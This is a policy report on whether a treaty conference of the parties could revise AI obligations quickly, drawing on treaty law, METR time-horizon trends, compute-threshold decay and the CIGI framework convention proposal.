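# Can a conference of the parties revise AI treaty obligations fast enough?

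## What a conference of the parties is and how it can change a treaty

A conference of the parties (COP) is the regular meeting of all the states that have joined a treaty. The delegates review how the treaty is working and develop its rules within limits the treaty sets. The treaties on climate change, tobacco, wetlands and hazardous waste each have one, and advocates of a treaty on advanced AI have proposed one for it too.

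Suppose states agree to test every AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a compute threshold), and attach a list of dangerous abilities to test for. A year later, developers reach the same abilities with a tenth of the computation, and a new ability appears that is not on the list. Every party is still obeying the treaty, but it no longer covers the models that worried its drafters. Someone has to lower the threshold and add the new ability to the list. Where the drafters put the original number strongly affects who may make these changes, whose agreement they need and how many months pass before the new number binds anyone.

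### Who meets, and how often

Lawyers use the term "conference of the parties" (COP) narrowly. *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025), an Institute of International Law resolution on environmental treaties, defines a COP as an intergovernmental body that a treaty establishes and that comprises all its parties. This excludes the assemblies of international organisations and the one-off diplomatic conferences at which states negotiate a treaty. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, made a similar distinction in 2018. Governments meeting as a COP act as parties to one treaty, rather than as members of an organisation, as they do at the World Trade Organization. A COP can therefore do only what its own treaty allows, and two bodies with the same name may have quite different powers.

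*The New International Law-Makers* (Wiersema, 2009) describes how conferences of the parties (COPs) usually work under environmental treaties. Each state party sends representatives and has one vote. Some COPs also admit non-governmental organisations and states that are not parties, which can observe and sometimes join the discussion but cannot vote. COPs meet every year, every two years or every few years. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold review conferences only every five years.

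Between sessions, the treaty's permanent staff, called the secretariat, handles administration. Subsidiary bodies, which answer to the COP, do technical and scientific groundwork and often negotiate a text before the full conference sees it. Neither the secretariat nor the subsidiary bodies can normally change an obligation. The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change makes the COP its "supreme body" and gives it 13 specific tasks, including examining the parties' obligations.

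### The framework convention and its protocols

The climate treaty is a framework convention, in which states first settled the aims, principles and institutions and left the detailed duties to later instruments. These are usually protocols, separate treaties that bind only the states that ratify them. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, usually after approval at home. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter by Villalobos and Maas on whether AI needs a framework convention, says that such a treaty normally contains objectives for everything that follows, broad commitments such as a duty to take "measures" or develop policies, and bodies to carry the work on, including a COP and a secretariat. The broad commitments, though vague, are binding from the day the convention enters into force.

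States tend to choose this model when they cannot yet agree on the details, or do not know enough to write them. A vague text is less controversial, so more governments will sign it. Joining also lets a state take part in the later negotiations, which a few powerful states might otherwise hold among themselves. The model also suits new technologies, because a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it has become hard to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Villalobos and Maas argue that this favours settling the general treaty early and the specific rules later. If states wrote a detailed treaty in a hurry, they could be stuck with its mistakes for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

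States can also mix the two approaches. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste sets out detailed duties on transport in its own text, but its drafters left liability to a later protocol.

A new protocol can take many years. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force eleven and twenty-two years after the climate convention. The Paris Agreement is not formally a protocol, but it serves the same purpose. For two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the gaps were ten and twenty-one years. The ozone treaties are the major exception, as the Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after its parent convention. These gaps overstate the delay somewhat, because states did not start work on the later agreements as soon as the conventions took effect. Even so, a COP that needed a new protocol for every change of threshold would be of little use for AI,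 so it will need simpler procedures to keep up.

### What a state has to accept

By default, a treaty amendment binds only the parties that accept it. This rule comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general law of treaties. Under Articles 39 and 40, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and every party has the right to be notified of a proposed amendment and to take part in negotiating it.

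When only some parties accept an amendment, two versions of a treaty can be in force side by side. If sixty states accept a cut in the AI threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations and twenty refuse, the sixty owe one another the stricter duty, but the old threshold still applies between the sixty and the twenty. A state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty, unless it declares otherwise, but the old terms apply between it and the twenty. Neither version binds a state that never joined.

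Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and drafters have used that exception often. States can agree in advance to a procedure by which later changes will bind them. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, argues that the innovations in environmental treaties still do not depart significantly from the principle of consent. That seems legally right, since each state consented to the procedure. Agreeing to such a procedure is politically harder, because a government is accepting numbers it has not seen.

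### Five routes, from guideline to new treaty

A COP may have up to five ways to change what its parties must do, though few treaties specify all five. In the table, "consensus" means adoption without a formal objection.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Fresh ratification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive decision or guideline | The COP, usually by consensus | Usually nobody by itself, but it guides how all parties read the treaty | No |
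| Decision under a power in the treaty | The COP, by consensus or a set majority | All parties, if the treaty makes such decisions binding | No |
| Change to a technical annex | The COP, by consensus or a set majority | Commonly all parties except those that opt out | Usually not |
| Amendment | The COP, then each state for itself | The states that accept it, once enough have done so | Usually |
| New protocol | The negotiating states, then each state for itself | The states that ratify it, once it enters into force | Yes |

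An interpretive decision settles what a treaty covers without changing its words. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological agents that have no peaceful justification. In 1991, as the International Law Commission recounts, its parties specified, without needing ratification, that this includes agents harmful to plants and animals as well as to humans. The parties to the Ramsar Convention on wetlands have made larger changes by similar means. The convention's text has only sparse criteria for choosing which wetlands to list, and its original concern was waterfowl. According to Wiersema, successive COPs have modified the criteria to include fish, river basins and coastal systems.

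An AI COP could use this route to decide, for example, how to count the computation used to train a model in several stages. It could hardly use it to lower a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, because no one could reasonably interpret 10²⁶ as 10²⁵.

The COP can do that only if the treaty's drafters gave it the power. Article 4(8) of the Paris Agreement requires each party to follow the COP's decisions when supplying information with its nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate plan it writes for itself, so the duty changes when the COP revises the requirements. The Montreal Protocol includes a stronger power, called adjustment, which allows a two-thirds vote to tighten limits on listed substances even for parties that voted against the change. Drafters of an AI treaty could do something comparable by writing "above the threshold that the conference sets" instead of a fixed figure.

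They could also put the figure in an annex. Treaties commonly keep lists of substances or species there because the lists need regular updating, and many let a change take effect on a set date for every party that has not objected. This tacit acceptance means the change does not have to wait for parliaments to approve it. Under the climate convention, a new annex binds all parties except those that give notice that they do not accept it. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, a party can enter a reservation to a change in the main lists. The weakness is that states can opt out, and for AI, which states object matters more than how many. If only a few countries host the developers of the largest models, an objection from one of them could defeat most of the purpose of the change.

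An amendment alters the text of the treaty itself. After the COP adopts one, each state still has to ratify it by its own constitutional procedure, and the change takes effect only when enough have done so. The Basel Convention, for example, requires acceptance by three-fourths of the parties, but it was unclear which parties made up the total. The United Nations lawyers responsible for the count used the number of parties on the day of each acceptance, so the threshold rose as new states joined. According to the International Law Commission, the COP decided in 2011 to count only the states that were parties when it adopted the amendment. The parties had, in effect, used an interpretive decision to make a stalled amendment procedure easier to complete. Japan accepted this "only in this particular instance".

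A protocol is a new treaty that states must join separately. The Kyoto Protocol has its own conditions for entry into force and its own parties, all of which must also belong to the climate convention. Only the protocol's parties take decisions under it, so a willing group can go ahead without the other states. An AI protocol could benefit from this, but the states that stay out may include those whose developers it most needs to reach.

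### When a decision changes what the treaty means

The line between guidance and law is not always clear. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, anyone who interprets a treaty must take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" about its interpretation or application. A COP decision can be such an agreement. The International Law Commission proposes that it counts as one if it expresses agreement in substance among the parties on what the treaty means.

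A decision adopted by consensus is not necessarily an agreement of all the parties on how to interpret the treaty. In 2002 the president of the biodiversity COP declared a set of guiding principles on invasive species adopted although Australia maintained a formal objection, and it would be odd to call the result an agreement of all the parties. Other decisions do not qualify because the delegates meant only to offer practical options, not to interpret the treaty. Even a decision that qualifies is not necessarily binding, though a court must give it appropriate weight alongside the treaty's text, context and purpose. The Institute of International Law concluded that the legal effects of COP decisions can be identified "only on a case-by-case basis", which is accurate but not much help to a government trying to determine its obligations.

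The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, held in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations that states need to consult COP decisions when they interpret their duties under the climate treaties. The court said that a COP decision may create binding obligations where the treaty provides for them, citing Article 4(8) of the Paris Agreement as an example. A decision may also count as a subsequent agreement, to the extent that it expresses the parties' agreement in substance on how to interpret the treaty.

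The judges then used COP decisions to interpret the Paris Agreement, whose text pairs a limit of well below 2°C with efforts to stay within 1.5°C. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported that the Court pointed to later decisions of the parties when it treated 1.5°C as the threshold. No parliament ratified that change of emphasis. This is good evidence that a COP decision can have a large legal effect without ratification, but it took a court case to establish the effect, and nobody could have planned a regulatory timetable around it. On the Court's reading, decisions under the climate convention can interpret its obligations or give them substance, but they do not abrogate or modify them. Wiersema had earlier called this "thickening", meaning that COP decisions seldom stand alone as new rules but add detail to duties the parties already have.

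This legal weight may make guidelines, the lightest route, somewhat slower to adopt. Lima, writing about the opinion ahead of the 2025 climate summit in Belém, expected negotiators to quote language from earlier COPs and claim new legal effect for it, and states to contest which phrases are merely political. If delegates think a court may one day hold them to a guideline, they will probably bargain over guidelines almost as hard as they do over treaties.

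### Revision time

This report compares the speed of these routes by their revision time, the number of months from a formal proposal to change an obligation until the change becomes binding. Revision time includes any notice period, the wait for a COP session, the negotiations, and any delay after adoption.

The wait for a COP's next session can be long by the standards of AI. A proposal that arrives at a random moment waits six months on average if the COP meets once a year, and twelve if it meets every two years. After adoption, the delay depends on the route. A decision under a treaty power can take effect at once or on a date that the treaty fixes, while a change to an annex has to wait until the period for objections ends. Ratification can go on indefinitely. States adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, and it entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years later.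 States can shorten such a wait by applying a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, but they have to agree to that too.

An amendment may bind some parties years before others, or never bind them, so anyone giving a figure for revision time also has to say which parties the change binds. A lower AI threshold that has taken effect for sixty states has little practical effect if none of them is home to a frontier developer.

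Revision time ends when the change binds. States may then need more time to write it into domestic law, give a regulator the necessary powers and tell companies what to do. The two periods are easy to confuse, because ratification also happens at home and often involves the same parliament, and some states pass the legislation before they ratify. Legally, a state that ignores a change is in breach only once the change binds it, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention then prevents it from using its own internal law as an excuse. Anyone worried about a particular dangerous model should care about the sum of the two periods, since companies mostly answer to domestic law. But revision time is the fairer test of a COP, because a slow legislature would delay an international rule whichever body had made it.

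## How fast AI capabilities change and which treaty terms would go out of date

Whether a revision time of eighteen months is short enough depends on how much AI changes in that time. The best-known estimate of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on 20 November 2026.

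### Time horizons and how fast they double

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and times them. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can usually check the answers. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

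log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates for each AI. The chance is even when log₂ t equals a/b, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about two hours, though AI agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks rather than the AI's chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

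The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing The Information for both figures, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

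METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), found that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and revised the estimate to about four months for recent models. A commentary on that change, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, points out that METR had suspected a faster trend in its first paper but had only six data points to support it.

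A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. That is about tenfold in one year and about a hundredfold in two. The table compares the three estimates.

| Months elapsed | Doubling every 7 months (March 2025) | Every 4 months (January 2026) | Every 3.6 months (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
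| 18 | 5.9 times | 23 times | 32 times |
| 24 | 11 times | 64 times | 102 times |

On the latest estimate, horizons would triple in six months, the average wait for the next session of a COP that meets annually. The estimated growth rate has also risen, so a drafter who planned in March 2025 for elevenfold growth over two years would have had reason twenty months later to plan for hundredfold growth.

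### What the doubling time leaves out

A tenfold increase in the horizon does not mean a tenfold gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs from the earlier suite, and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are about as hard for an AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn against assuming that the relationship between human time and difficulty will hold for longer tasks. They also thought it would be difficult to extend the benchmark beyond the 30-hour tasks it then had. METR has since extended it, but the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

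The trend seems more reliable than the individual time-horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally robust, horizons grow between eightfold and thirteenfold a year, a range that makes little difference to treaty design.

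A larger doubt is that the trend may not describe work outside the test. METR included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of them useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for them.

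Evidence from workplaces points the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the method, because Naam converted scores on a different capability index into METR-style horizons. Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted, which matters more for a treaty than the size of the gap. Four months at one company is limited evidence,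 but if the pattern holds, rules about AI in ordinary work would go out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

The pace could also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's research in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

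The length of a task is a poor measure of its danger. A model could give someone harmful advice in a minute and spend the equivalent of a week on a harmless accounting program. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart of task lengths does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. The fast trend is probably a better guide to hacking ability than to, say, political manipulation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Hacking is similar, because an attempt plainly works or fails.

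### Measurements go out of date too

A COP that wanted to revise its rules would need to know what current models can do, and in 2026 the measurements fell behind the models. The tasks METR used for its first estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By March, models were completing so many of the tasks that small choices in the analysis had begun to affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. On 8 May, METR added a notice that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was then using.

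*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a mid-January forecast that the longest time horizon of any AI model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks after making it, Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative, because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to about thirteen months of progress at the current pace. If a treaty had required a licence for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, neither the developer nor a regulator could have shown whether Opus 4.6 needed one.

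Six months passed between the May notice and the new suite, long enough for time horizons to triple. METR also says it skips some releases and that a single evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks.

The problem extends beyond METR. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get some of it right and some of it wrong, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* observes that models now pass through this middle range very quickly. Harder tests can be built, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that they keep getting more expensive to create, partly because test developers have to pay experts to attempt them. Scientific panels face a similar difficulty, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

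### Which terms would age first

These changes would make only some treaty terms out of date. The table lists six kinds of term, starting with those likely to go out of date soonest. The examples are hypothetical, and the lifetimes are rough judgments.

| Kind of term | Example | What would make it out of date | Likely useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | "Developers shall run this set of tasks" | Models pass nearly everything, or developers train for the test | Months |
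| Compute threshold | "Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" | Developers need less computation for the same ability | Months to about two years |
| List of dangerous capabilities | "Help with making pathogens; autonomous hacking" | A danger appears that the list omits | One to several years |
| Reporting duty | "Report serious incidents within fifteen days" | New kinds of incident or developer fall outside the definitions | Several years |
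| Outright prohibition | "No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" | Little, if the ban names an outcome | Decades |
| General principle | "Parties shall take appropriate measures to prevent serious harm" | Very little | Decades |

Autonomous hacking will still be dangerous in ten years, so a treaty's list of dangerous capabilities can keep that entry, though the list will become incomplete. But the test that shows whether a model can hack may be useless within a year. If drafters put the capability and its test in the same clause, the whole clause will go out of date as quickly as the test.

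Reporting duties have a similar weakness. A duty to report incidents could last for years, but if it applies only to models above a compute threshold, it will stop covering the right models once that threshold is out of date. How long a prohibition lasts also depends on how its drafters define it. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would not need a new number when models improve, but a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations is a compute threshold with a harsher penalty and would go out of date just as quickly. The Biological Weapons Convention, which defines its ban by purpose, is an encouraging precedent for bans on particular uses.

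The general principles last longest mainly because they leave the difficult questions open. "Appropriate measures" will never go out of date, but a company cannot tell from those words whether it must test its next model. A treaty made up only of such terms would rarely need revision, but it would have little effect on what developers do. Most of the terms that give developers clear instructions will need repeated revision.

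### How a compute threshold misses a model

Take again a treaty that applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the treaty requires tests because the model can carry out serious cyberattacks. Other developers then find more efficient training methods. If the computation needed for the same ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

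C(t) = 2 × 10²⁶ / g^t

With g = 3, a new model of equal ability needs only 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year. It is just as dangerous as the first model, but the treaty does not cover it. The computation needed drops below the threshold once g^t exceeds 2, which takes a little under eight months, or less than four months if efficiency improves tenfold a year. Both rates are assumptions made for this example.

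A wider margin helps. The next table gives the time until an equally capable model escapes the threshold.

| Computation used for the first model | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ (twice the threshold) | About 8 months | About 4 months |
| 10²⁷ (ten times the threshold) | About 25 months | 12 months |

The most capable models may stay above the computation threshold, because their developers can use efficiency gains to train stronger models. The threshold fails first for the developers behind them, who can reach last year's dangerous abilities with less computation. A treaty meant to control a particular dangerous ability therefore has to keep lowering the threshold. If the treaty is meant to cover only the leading developers, the original threshold may work for longer, and may even become too low as more companies train large models.

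To keep up with a threefold yearly gain, the COP would have to cut the threshold to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. But the lower threshold would also cover models that other developers had trained inefficiently with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, even if those models had no dangerous capabilities. Drafters could write a falling schedule into the treaty, but they would have to guess the yearly gain, g. If they assumed a threefold gain and the true figure was tenfold, the model in the example would need only 2 × 10²⁴ operations after two years, less than a fifth of the reduced threshold.

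Developers are best placed to know the true figure, and they have commercial reasons to keep it secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A COP that wanted to set the threshold correctly would ask for similar information.

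## The case that a framework convention with a COP can keep pace

Advocates of a framework convention on AI accept that its detailed rules would need frequent revision, so they want to put those rules in instruments that a standing body can update, rather than in the convention's main text, which is hardest to change. Villalobos and Maas made the legal case for this in 2024, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a more detailed plan that year. Other writers borrow a different idea from the Paris Agreement, under which each state sets and renews its own commitments.

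### One wide treaty or several narrow ones

Villalobos and Maas compare a framework convention with what they call the piecemeal approach, in which states negotiate separate treaties that each regulate one issue in detail. Narrow treaties often have stronger enforcement. For example, the main text of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a duty to accept safeguards, while most framework conventions leave such provisions to protocols or omit them.

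States might conclude the wrong set of narrow treaties. Villalobos and Maas describe how two rival treaties could emerge. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties mild enough to protect their lead. Countries that felt excluded, possibly led by China, might respond with a treaty that emphasised benefit-sharing and strict measures against AI risks. A single convention could cover both agendas in general terms and leave the details to later protocols. This would probably make revision faster too, because a COP that included both the United States and China could change a rule once, while rival blocs would have to change it twice and keep the two versions consistent.

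A general duty also usually sets a minimum but no maximum, so a government that wants stricter rules can pass them without waiting for the COP.

Even so, Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid to a pure framework, with general commitments where states disagree and detailed obligations where they already agree. They question whether it is safe to begin with vague duties alone, because AI risks may be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair. Their examples of common ground include bans on highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, that might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or that people could very easily misuse. An international institution would verify compliance from the start. If states could not accept a full verification system, they could create a basic one and let the COP develop it without a protocol. The convention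 would also list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and would make access to markets and to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance.

The ban on long-range planning shows how quickly a point of agreement can become disputed. If states had adopted such a ban in 2024, they might well be arguing now about whether products already on sale violate it, because models can finish week-long tasks. Even the firmest obligations in a hybrid treaty would need definitions that someone could update.

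Villalobos and Maas concede that some governments will treat the minimum as all they need to do, and that others may ratify the convention and then refuse the protocols that give it content. They also concede that if states ratify different protocols, the regime will fragment anyway. They add, citing the international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, that the need for a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, which makes a quick and specific protocol less likely. They think good design would reduce these problems but not guarantee success. Their case for the convention is mainly that the alternatives look worse, and they conclude that it "might be the only tractable avenue ahead".

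### The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges

The CIGI proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), combines a thinner convention with a much more detailed first protocol. It suggests an overall objective of "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity, which it divides into sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. The convention would set out shared principles, such as preparing for the worst case while staying adaptable, and would create a COP. The convention could leave other institutions to the protocols, so states would not have to design them before agreeing on anything.

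They list nine possible protocols:

- **Benefits:** access to safe AI tools and skills; the use of AI to produce global public goods; the sharing of productivity gains.
- **Risks:** public safety; concentration of power; AI persuasion that threatens freedom of thought; military AI.
- **Decisions:** how to decide on AI developments that affect everyone; global reflection on the possible arrival of human-level or sentient AI.

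States could negotiate and sign each protocol separately, so a dispute over military AI need not delay rules on public safety. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want an early protocol on safety because they think AI could become capable of catastrophic harm within a few years. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by their assessed risk to global public safety.

| Assessed risk | Who may develop the system |
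|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to whatever national rules apply |
| Manageable | Licence holders that meet common global standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until adequate safety and control methods exist |

None of these tiers contains a compute threshold. Governments would decide how much risk to tolerate, as they do for nuclear plants, where regulators typically require the yearly chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000. Scientists would then judge which AI systems fall into which tier, using tests for dangerous capabilities and proxies such as training compute. If developers found a way to produce a dangerous capability with less compute, scientists would raise the assessed risk of smaller models without changing the tiers.

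Five institutions would share the work. A council would make the political decisions, including where to set the tiers and when to amend the protocol. A scientific commission would keep the risk assessments up to date. An agency would write licensing standards and monitor compliance, the joint laboratory would develop the riskiest permitted systems, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The COP's main job would therefore be to get the protocols written, and it would do little of the fast work itself.

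Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate when scientists disagree about a system's risk. This would help when measurements are as uncertain as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Under the hypothetical 24-hour licence limit, a regulator following this rule would have used the top of METR's range and required a licence unless the developer produced better evidence. The rule would be much harder to accept at the higher tiers, where an overestimate could force a company to hand its most valuable product to an international laboratory.

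### The safety protocol in action

Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate the protocol with two opposite scenarios. In one, capabilities advance more slowly than expected and researchers find good ways to control AI. Few if any systems could cause a global catastrophe, so national governments would handle most regulation. International rules would cover basics such as protecting powerful models from hackers and preventing the open release of models that could cause widespread harm. The joint laboratory would have little to do, and no system would be banned outright.

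In the other scenario, capabilities advance rapidly and nobody can reliably control the AI systems. Licensing would then have to stop companies inside the regime from building dangerous models and stop everyone outside it from obtaining the computing power needed to build them. Only the joint laboratory could develop many of the most advanced systems, and even it would not train the most powerful models possible. The world could also move between the scenarios. A breakthrough in safety research might allow looser rules, while a sudden gain in training efficiency might let many more developers build dangerous models.

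The same treaty could thus produce light or heavy regulation without a new round of ratification, but it is less clear how quickly it could move from one to the other. Suppose new tests show that a licensed model already on sale belongs in the joint laboratory. The commission would raise its risk assessment, but it would also give "technical advice and recommendations" to the council and the agency, which suggests that one of them might have to act before the company's duties changed. The proposal does not specify how the council would vote. If it needed consensus, the company's home state could block the change indefinitely. The change might take only weeks if drafters gave the commission's assessments automatic effect.

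### Commitments that states renew themselves

Parties to the Paris Agreement replace their self-written climate plans, the NDCs, with stronger ones every five years. Minnerop's *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake* classifies these plans as unilateral acts that the treaty prescribes, meaning each state must submit a plan but chooses its content. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, whose collectively negotiated, binding targets probably discouraged some large polluters from joining. Leaving the targets to each government probably helped Paris attract more than 190 parties.

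An AI version could require each state to publish the compute threshold above which it licenses models, the tests it mandates and the date of its next update. A government that hosts a frontier developer could then tighten its commitment as soon as its own law allowed, without waiting for a COP session or for any other state to ratify, which potentially makes this the fastest option. Drafters could copy Article 4(11) of the Paris Agreement, which lets a party strengthen its plan at any time. They would also need a much shorter cycle than the agreement's five-year one, because at the current pace time horizons would grow about tenfold in one year and a hundred-thousandfold in five.

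In July 2026, Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argued for a Paris-style agreement on AI in *What AI Governance Demands* (republished as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*). It would combine regularly updated commitments with the testing, limits and verification used in nuclear control. The agreement would include common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for extra scrutiny, mandatory incident reports and independent tests of dangerous systems. Technical bodies would regularly review all of these, and political bodies could impose consequences on states that ignored their commitments.

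*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* also seeks a middle course, arguing that imposed goals do not increase participation and complete freedom does not produce results. It recommends separate layers for different areas of AI, introduced in phases, with technical help for developing countries.

The obvious weakness is that a state can set itself an easy target or miss a hard one. Harvard International Review notes that Paris parties have no legal duty to achieve their pledges, and that governments may avoid criticising others for fear of exposing their own failures. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that by September 2025, only 57 of 194 parties had filed the plans due that February. The United States and China may be even less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions, because each fears that its restraint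 would help the other. Palacio proposes adding verification and consequences, but many states were willing to join Paris because it threatened so few consequences, and a stricter AI version might lose the participation that made the model attractive.

### What the view needs to be true

All these designs depend on early agreement about at least a core of duties, and there is some evidence that such agreement is possible. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that the major powers are now converging on catastrophic risks, despite their rivalry over nearly everything else. The step-by-step approach also has support among Chinese researchers. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing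 a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, recommends a United Nations platform that could gradually create duties through conventions, and gives the climate convention as an example.

However, agreeing that a risk is serious is much easier than agreeing on a limit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the only binding AI treaty, from the Council of Europe, creates no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models. All 193 United Nations members took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the next session is not until May 2027. The separate series of AI summits still relies on informal rules and an ad hoc secretariat,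 according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026).

Protocols would also have to follow quickly. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which states concluded less than three years after its parent convention. Climate negotiators were fairly quick at first too. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* recounts that the first climate COP, in Berlin, helped pave the way for the Kyoto Protocol two years later. But two years is a long time at the current pace of AI, and states would still have to ratify the protocol. The deadlines that Villalobos and Maas suggest might help, though states obliged to negotiate could still fail to agree. Preparing the convention and the first protocol together would be safer. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt both as soon as possible, and would let a core group start the safety protocol before others join.

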